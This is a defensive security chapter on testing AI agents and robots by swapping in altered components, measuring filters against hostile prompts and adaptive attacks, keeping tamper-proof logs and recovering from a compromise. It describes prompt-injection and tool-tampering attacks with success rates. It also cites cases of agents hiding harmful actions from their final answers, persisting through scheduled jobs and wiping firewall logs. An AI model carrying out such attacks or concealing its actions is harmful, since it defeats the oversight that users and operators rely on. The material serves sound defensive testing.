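An authorization gate, like every other control described so far, protects a system only if someone has configured it correctly and left it on. The most direct way to check is for a tester to tamper with an isolated copy of the system, replacing one component at a time with a harmless altered version. The tester then records which control, if any, stopped the resulting action and whether an alarm reached a person.

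### Replacing one component at a time

The test copy needs its own keys, test accounts and invented documents, so that a mistake can't send real meeting minutes to a stranger. The robot can stand on blocks with its wheels off the floor. Otherwise, the copy should run the same code as the real system. When Nima Dorzhiev first measured the text filter in *RIPA*, he used a simplified version, and 52.6% of the disguised attacks got through. With the filter the robot actually used, 10.2% did.

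The tables list the results that a well-protected system should produce. The tester writes the actual results beside them.

| Office assistant | Harmless alteration | Control that should stop it | Expected alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` definition | An extra sentence redirects mail to a test address | Hash comparison, before the model reads the text | A request to review the change |
| Contacts tool | It returns a test address for Dana | Authorization gate | A rejected recipient |
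| Monday's minutes | An extra line asks for a copy to a test address | Authorization gate | A blocked call |
| File server code | It tries to open a dummy file in another folder | Isolation | A denied file access |
| Minutes skill | Its setup script creates an empty file | Pinned hash, before installation | A refused installation |
| Mail server code | It copies each message to a test mailbox | None | An extra recipient in the mail provider's log |

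| Hospital robot | Harmless alteration | Control that should stop it | Expected alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser readings | A program without a certificate reports an obstacle | ROS 2's security extension | A rejected program |
| Cloud model | A stand-in always proposes Station 103 | Authorization gate | A blocked plan |
| Wireless command | Someone resends an earlier command | Sequence number check | A rejected replay |
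| Motor firmware | An unsigned version lowers the speed limit | Signature check on the motor board | A failed start |
| Motor firmware | Someone installs an old signed version | Minimum version number | A refused update |
| Motor settings | The speed limit rises to 0.7 metres per second | Independent speed monitor | A power cut recorded by the monitor |

Each test takes three runs. The tester first confirms that the unaltered system completes its task, then tries the altered component with the relevant control turned off, and then tries it again with the control on. If the altered component has no effect in the second run, the alteration doesn't work, and a harmless third run wouldn't be evidence that the control works.

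A further run can test the next control. If the hash comparison stops the altered mail definition, the gate never receives a call to check, so the tester can approve the altered definition in the copy and see whether the gate blocks the test address.

The company should expect the altered mail server to succeed, since the calls it receives are correct. The real server runs on its publisher's computers, so the tester builds a stand-in that offers the same definition and secretly copies each message to an extra recipient. The test measures how long somebody takes to notice that recipient in the mail provider's log. If nobody reads the log, the company has no protection against this attack.

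The stand-in for the cloud model is useful because it is certain to misbehave. A backdoor, a false notice and a hijacked connection can all produce the same forbidden plan, and the gate should reject it in each case.

The nearest published equivalent is MCP Security Bench. Zhang and colleagues collected 304 ordinary tools for it and altered tools like these to make 405 attack tools. The benchmark's 12 attack types don't cover code that does something extra after a correct call, so a company that uses their method would have to add tests for that.

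Testing one component at a time also misses attacks that require compromising two. Camera images might reveal that laser readings are forged, unless the images have been forged too. A system with six components has 15 pairs to test, and a tester with little time could start with pairs that share a publisher or a key.

### What hostile prompts leave untested

Many security tests only send hostile prompts to the model and count how often it obeys. In the earlier notation, where the action is *h(f(g(x)))*, such a test varies *x* but not *g* or *h*. If the model refuses, no forbidden call reaches the gate, so the result is the same whether the gate works, is faulty or is missing. The test would also miss motor firmware that ignores its speed limit.

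A test report on the Reachy Mini Lite that covered only the 11 failed prompts would have been accurate but would have missed the open configuration page.

### How much a clean result proves

Prompts are still the right test for a control that reads text. Suppose 30 hostile messages all fail. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

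$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For 30 attempts or more, 3/*n* is a good approximation. An attacker with a 3% success rate who can send 100 messages should expect about three successes, so even 100 failures in a row are modest evidence that a defence works.

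The formula doesn't apply to repeated runs of the same fixed comparison. A hash check gives the same result every time, so a second run adds almost nothing. *AuthGuard-R*'s perfect score has the same weakness. For this kind of code, the tester learns more by trying different cases, such as a missing field, an expired mission or a crash halfway through the check.

Small samples can also make an attack look more reliable than it is. One attack in *RIPA* worked against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in all five runs Dorzhiev looked at, but in only 61 of 100 runs. With a true success rate of 61%, five successes in a row would occur about 8% of the time.

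In about 15 of the 100 runs, the model took more than eight seconds to answer, and Dorzhiev counted these timeouts as failed attacks, which lowered the success rate to 61%. Among the runs that finished, the attack succeeded about 72% of the time. Testers should record timeouts separately, because a slow connection doesn't show that the model resisted the attack.

#### Two inputs behind one average

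Dorzhiev's filter first searches each message for suspicious words and patterns. It blocks some messages at once and sends other doubtful ones to a second language model. It stopped every attack of the kinds it was designed to recognize. He then wrote 19 disguised attacks and tried each one 30 times.

Of the 570 attempts, 58 (10.2%) got past the filter and made the robot's model choose the attacker's destination. One input succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts and another in 28 of 30, while the other 17 never succeeded. The average understates the risk, because anyone who finds one of the two successful inputs can redirect the robot almost every time.

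The average also looks more precise than it is. Treating all 570 attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 13%. But Dorzhiev tested only 19 different inputs, and two successes out of 19 give an interval of about 1% to 33%. Even this wider interval assumes that the inputs are a random sample of what attackers would write, which they are not.

Three more inputs got past the filter, but the robot's model didn't act on them. The filter therefore missed five inputs in total. The first stage had passed all five as clean, so the second language model never checked them, and a better one would not have helped. The hospital would learn this only if it recorded which control stopped each attack.

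### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set measures how well a defence handles existing attacks. A real attacker can change each attempt based on the result of the last one. The developer may also have adjusted the defence until it passed that test set. Both make the defence's measured success rate higher than it would be against a real attacker.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of the older attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this particular model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used while developing it.

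The model is old, so these percentages are poor estimates for a current model. The method still makes sense, because a tester who adapts to the system can find weaknesses that a list of known attacks misses.

Repeated attempts also made attacks more successful. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost certainly include a success, so some attacks probably kept failing on the same tasks. CAISI also warns that an average hides differences in harm. Running a malicious program had both a high success rate and serious consequences, so a company should report its success rate separately from that of sending a harmless email.

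Defences designed against such attacks have often failed as well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that nobody should regard a defence as robust if it has been tested only against a fixed set of attacks. One of the paper's attacks, which improved through trial and error, beat a defence called Circuit Breakers in 100% of cases on a standard benchmark.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives practical rules for an adaptive test of web agents. The attacker can change pop-ups and web pages but not the user's task, the model or the defence. The test runs for up to ten rounds, and in each one the attacker learns how the defended agent responded and adapts the attack to that defence. A company could give its own tester ten rounds and report the result of the best attack as well as the average.

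Ten rounds are still few compared with the number of attacks the public can try. CAISI helped analyse a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. No hospital can match that, which is one reason to spend part of the testing time on controls that don't depend on how an attack is worded. For example, no wording can make a hash comparison accept a changed tool definition, so an attacker would have to find a way around the check.

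### Measuring the work that still gets done

Each test of a defence has to include ordinary tasks and count how many the system finishes, because a defence that blocks everything would also stop every attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter using a score that combines security and completed work. With the filter, the average score rose only from 33.7% to 34.9%, and GPT-5's score fell from 53.0% to 46.7%.

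They count a task as complete if the agent called the necessary tools, even if its answer was poor. A company can instead check whether Dana received the correct action items, or whether the package reached Station 101 on time.

The ordinary tasks should resemble real ones. Dorzhiev's filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but each command named only one destination zone, and the filter automatically blocks any message that names both. A similar rule in the hospital could reject a nurse's normal order to carry a package from Station 101 to Station 103. Even with better examples, zero errors in 20 tasks would still be consistent with a true error rate of about 14%.

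### Logs to keep before an attack

After an attack, investigators can use only what the system has already recorded. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends logging the model's version, inputs and outputs, along with tool calls, MCP messages and the identity behind each action. Robots also need some further records.

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
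|---|---|
| Complete model inputs and outputs, with the model's version | Whether a hostile instruction reached the model and what the model wrote |
| Tool definitions and their hashes | Which text the model read on the day |
| Tool calls, gate decisions and human approvals | Which actions the system attempted or carried out |
| Installations, updates and changes to settings | When the altered component arrived |
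| Logins, use of keys and network connections | Where data or credentials may have gone |
| Robot commands and raw sensor messages, with their senders | Whether someone forged a message |
| Firmware versions, startup reports and independent speed readings | Whether the robot's movements matched its commands |

The complete outputs matter because running the model again on the same input may produce a different answer. If all the entries for a task share an identifier, investigators can follow the task from the employee's request to the mail server.

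Logs need to record more than the agent's account name. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an attacker who takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's excessive privileges to approve payments. The log looks normal because a trusted agent approved the payments. An entry that also named the tool and the request that led to each payment would be more useful.

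The agencies recommend that agents have no permission to write to the logs. In another of their examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. A company can prevent this by sending each log entry to a separate computer that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change old ones.

Complete logs of the office assistant will also contain the private minutes, so the company has to restrict who can read the logs and decide in advance how long to keep them. CoSAI recommends setting the retention period while designing the system, because storage is limited and somebody will otherwise delete logs when the disk is full.

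### Why the model is a poor witness

When asked what happened, the assistant will usually give a clear answer, but that answer may be incomplete because the model has access only to its input. The input wouldn't include a copy of an email that the mail server secretly sent.

Asking an agent afterwards why it took an action also starts a new run of the model. The answer is newly written text, and it may give a plausible reason for an action that had a different cause. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that even an agent nobody has attacked may misrepresent its actions.

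Attackers can directly manipulate an agent's account of what it did. In the competition, over 400 participants tried to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. They succeeded against every model.

The model's account can still help investigators decide where to look, but they should check it against records that the agent couldn't change, such as the mail provider's list of recipients or video from a separate corridor camera. They may also want to use another AI system to summarize thousands of log entries, though CoSAI points out that attackers can target such a tool too. The logs may contain the original hostile instruction, so the tool should run in isolation without permission to send mail or change files.

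### The recovery sequence

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to write and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent's compromise before deploying it. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, proposes a framework based on two abilities, observing what an AI system does while it runs and isolating the part that causes trouble. For the two running examples, the sequence could be:

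1. Isolate the affected system. Disable the suspect tool and disconnect the laptop, or stop the robot safely and take it off the network.
2. Preserve the logs and a copy of the altered component.
3. Revoke every credential the component could reach, and create replacements on a clean computer.
4. Remove the component and whatever it installed.
5. Rebuild the software from sources with verified hashes or signatures.
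6. Review and approve the tool definitions again.
7. Reinstall the firmware on the robot's main computer and on each separate board.
8. Notify the people affected, the component's publisher and any authority the law requires.

#### Stopping the harm and keeping the evidence

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping the harm first, using reversible measures. If a robot is moving near patients, responders have to stop it before copying anything. If it is stationary, disconnecting it from the network often satisfies both recommendations, because its memory stays intact as long as the power is on, whereas restarting it could erase evidence.

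#### Replacing credentials

The inventory's column on what each component can reach shows which credentials to replace. If the altered mail server had a token for the employee's mailbox, the company must revoke that token even without evidence that anyone stole it. New credentials should go only to rebuilt machines, because a malicious program still running on a machine could copy them. The hospital also has to make sure every other robot rejects the old certificate.

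#### Finding what the component left behind

Deleting a skill may leave its effects in place. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, an agent using a skill for the social network Xiaohongshu scheduled ten jobs within 29 seconds, each set to run every minute. Together, the ten jobs would run 14,400 times a day, and such jobs can continue after the session ends. In another session, the agent kept trying to install skills after the user's program had disconnected.

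A skill can also leave a false entry in the agent's memory, which may influence later sessions. Investigators therefore have to check scheduled jobs, memory, instruction files, settings and newly installed programs. For instance, uninstalling the compromised Cline release might not have removed the second agent it installed. If investigators are unsure what was changed, erasing the machine is safer than trying to clean it.

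#### Rebuilding without restoring the attack

A recent backup may contain the malicious component. The company can use the installation log to choose a backup from before the attack, but it should still compare each component with its approved hash. It also has to check the list of approved hashes, since the attacker may have added one.

A tool definition can match its old hash and still contain a malicious sentence that the original reviewer missed. Somebody should read the definitions again, preferably someone who didn't approve them the first time.

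Altered firmware could report a successful update while leaving its own code in place, so the hospital or the robot's maker should install the replacement through a protected service connection that doesn't rely on the software already on the board. The replacement must also fix the flaw that let the attacker in. CoSAI's containment advice covers language models and software agents, so the hospital has to add physical steps such as this firmware replacement. The Australian Signals Directorate refers readers to separate principles from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment.

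#### Notifying others and returning to service

Some notifications can't wait for the repairs, even though notification comes last in the list. Dana may need to know that a stranger has her messages, and other hospitals may be running the same firmware. Telling the robot's maker early also lets it meet its own legal deadlines.

Before the robot returns to work, the hospital should run a harmless version of the attack in the isolated copy and confirm that a control now stops it. CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases with closer monitoring than usual. The robot could first carry empty boxes in a quiet corridor, then linen, and only later medicine to Station 101.
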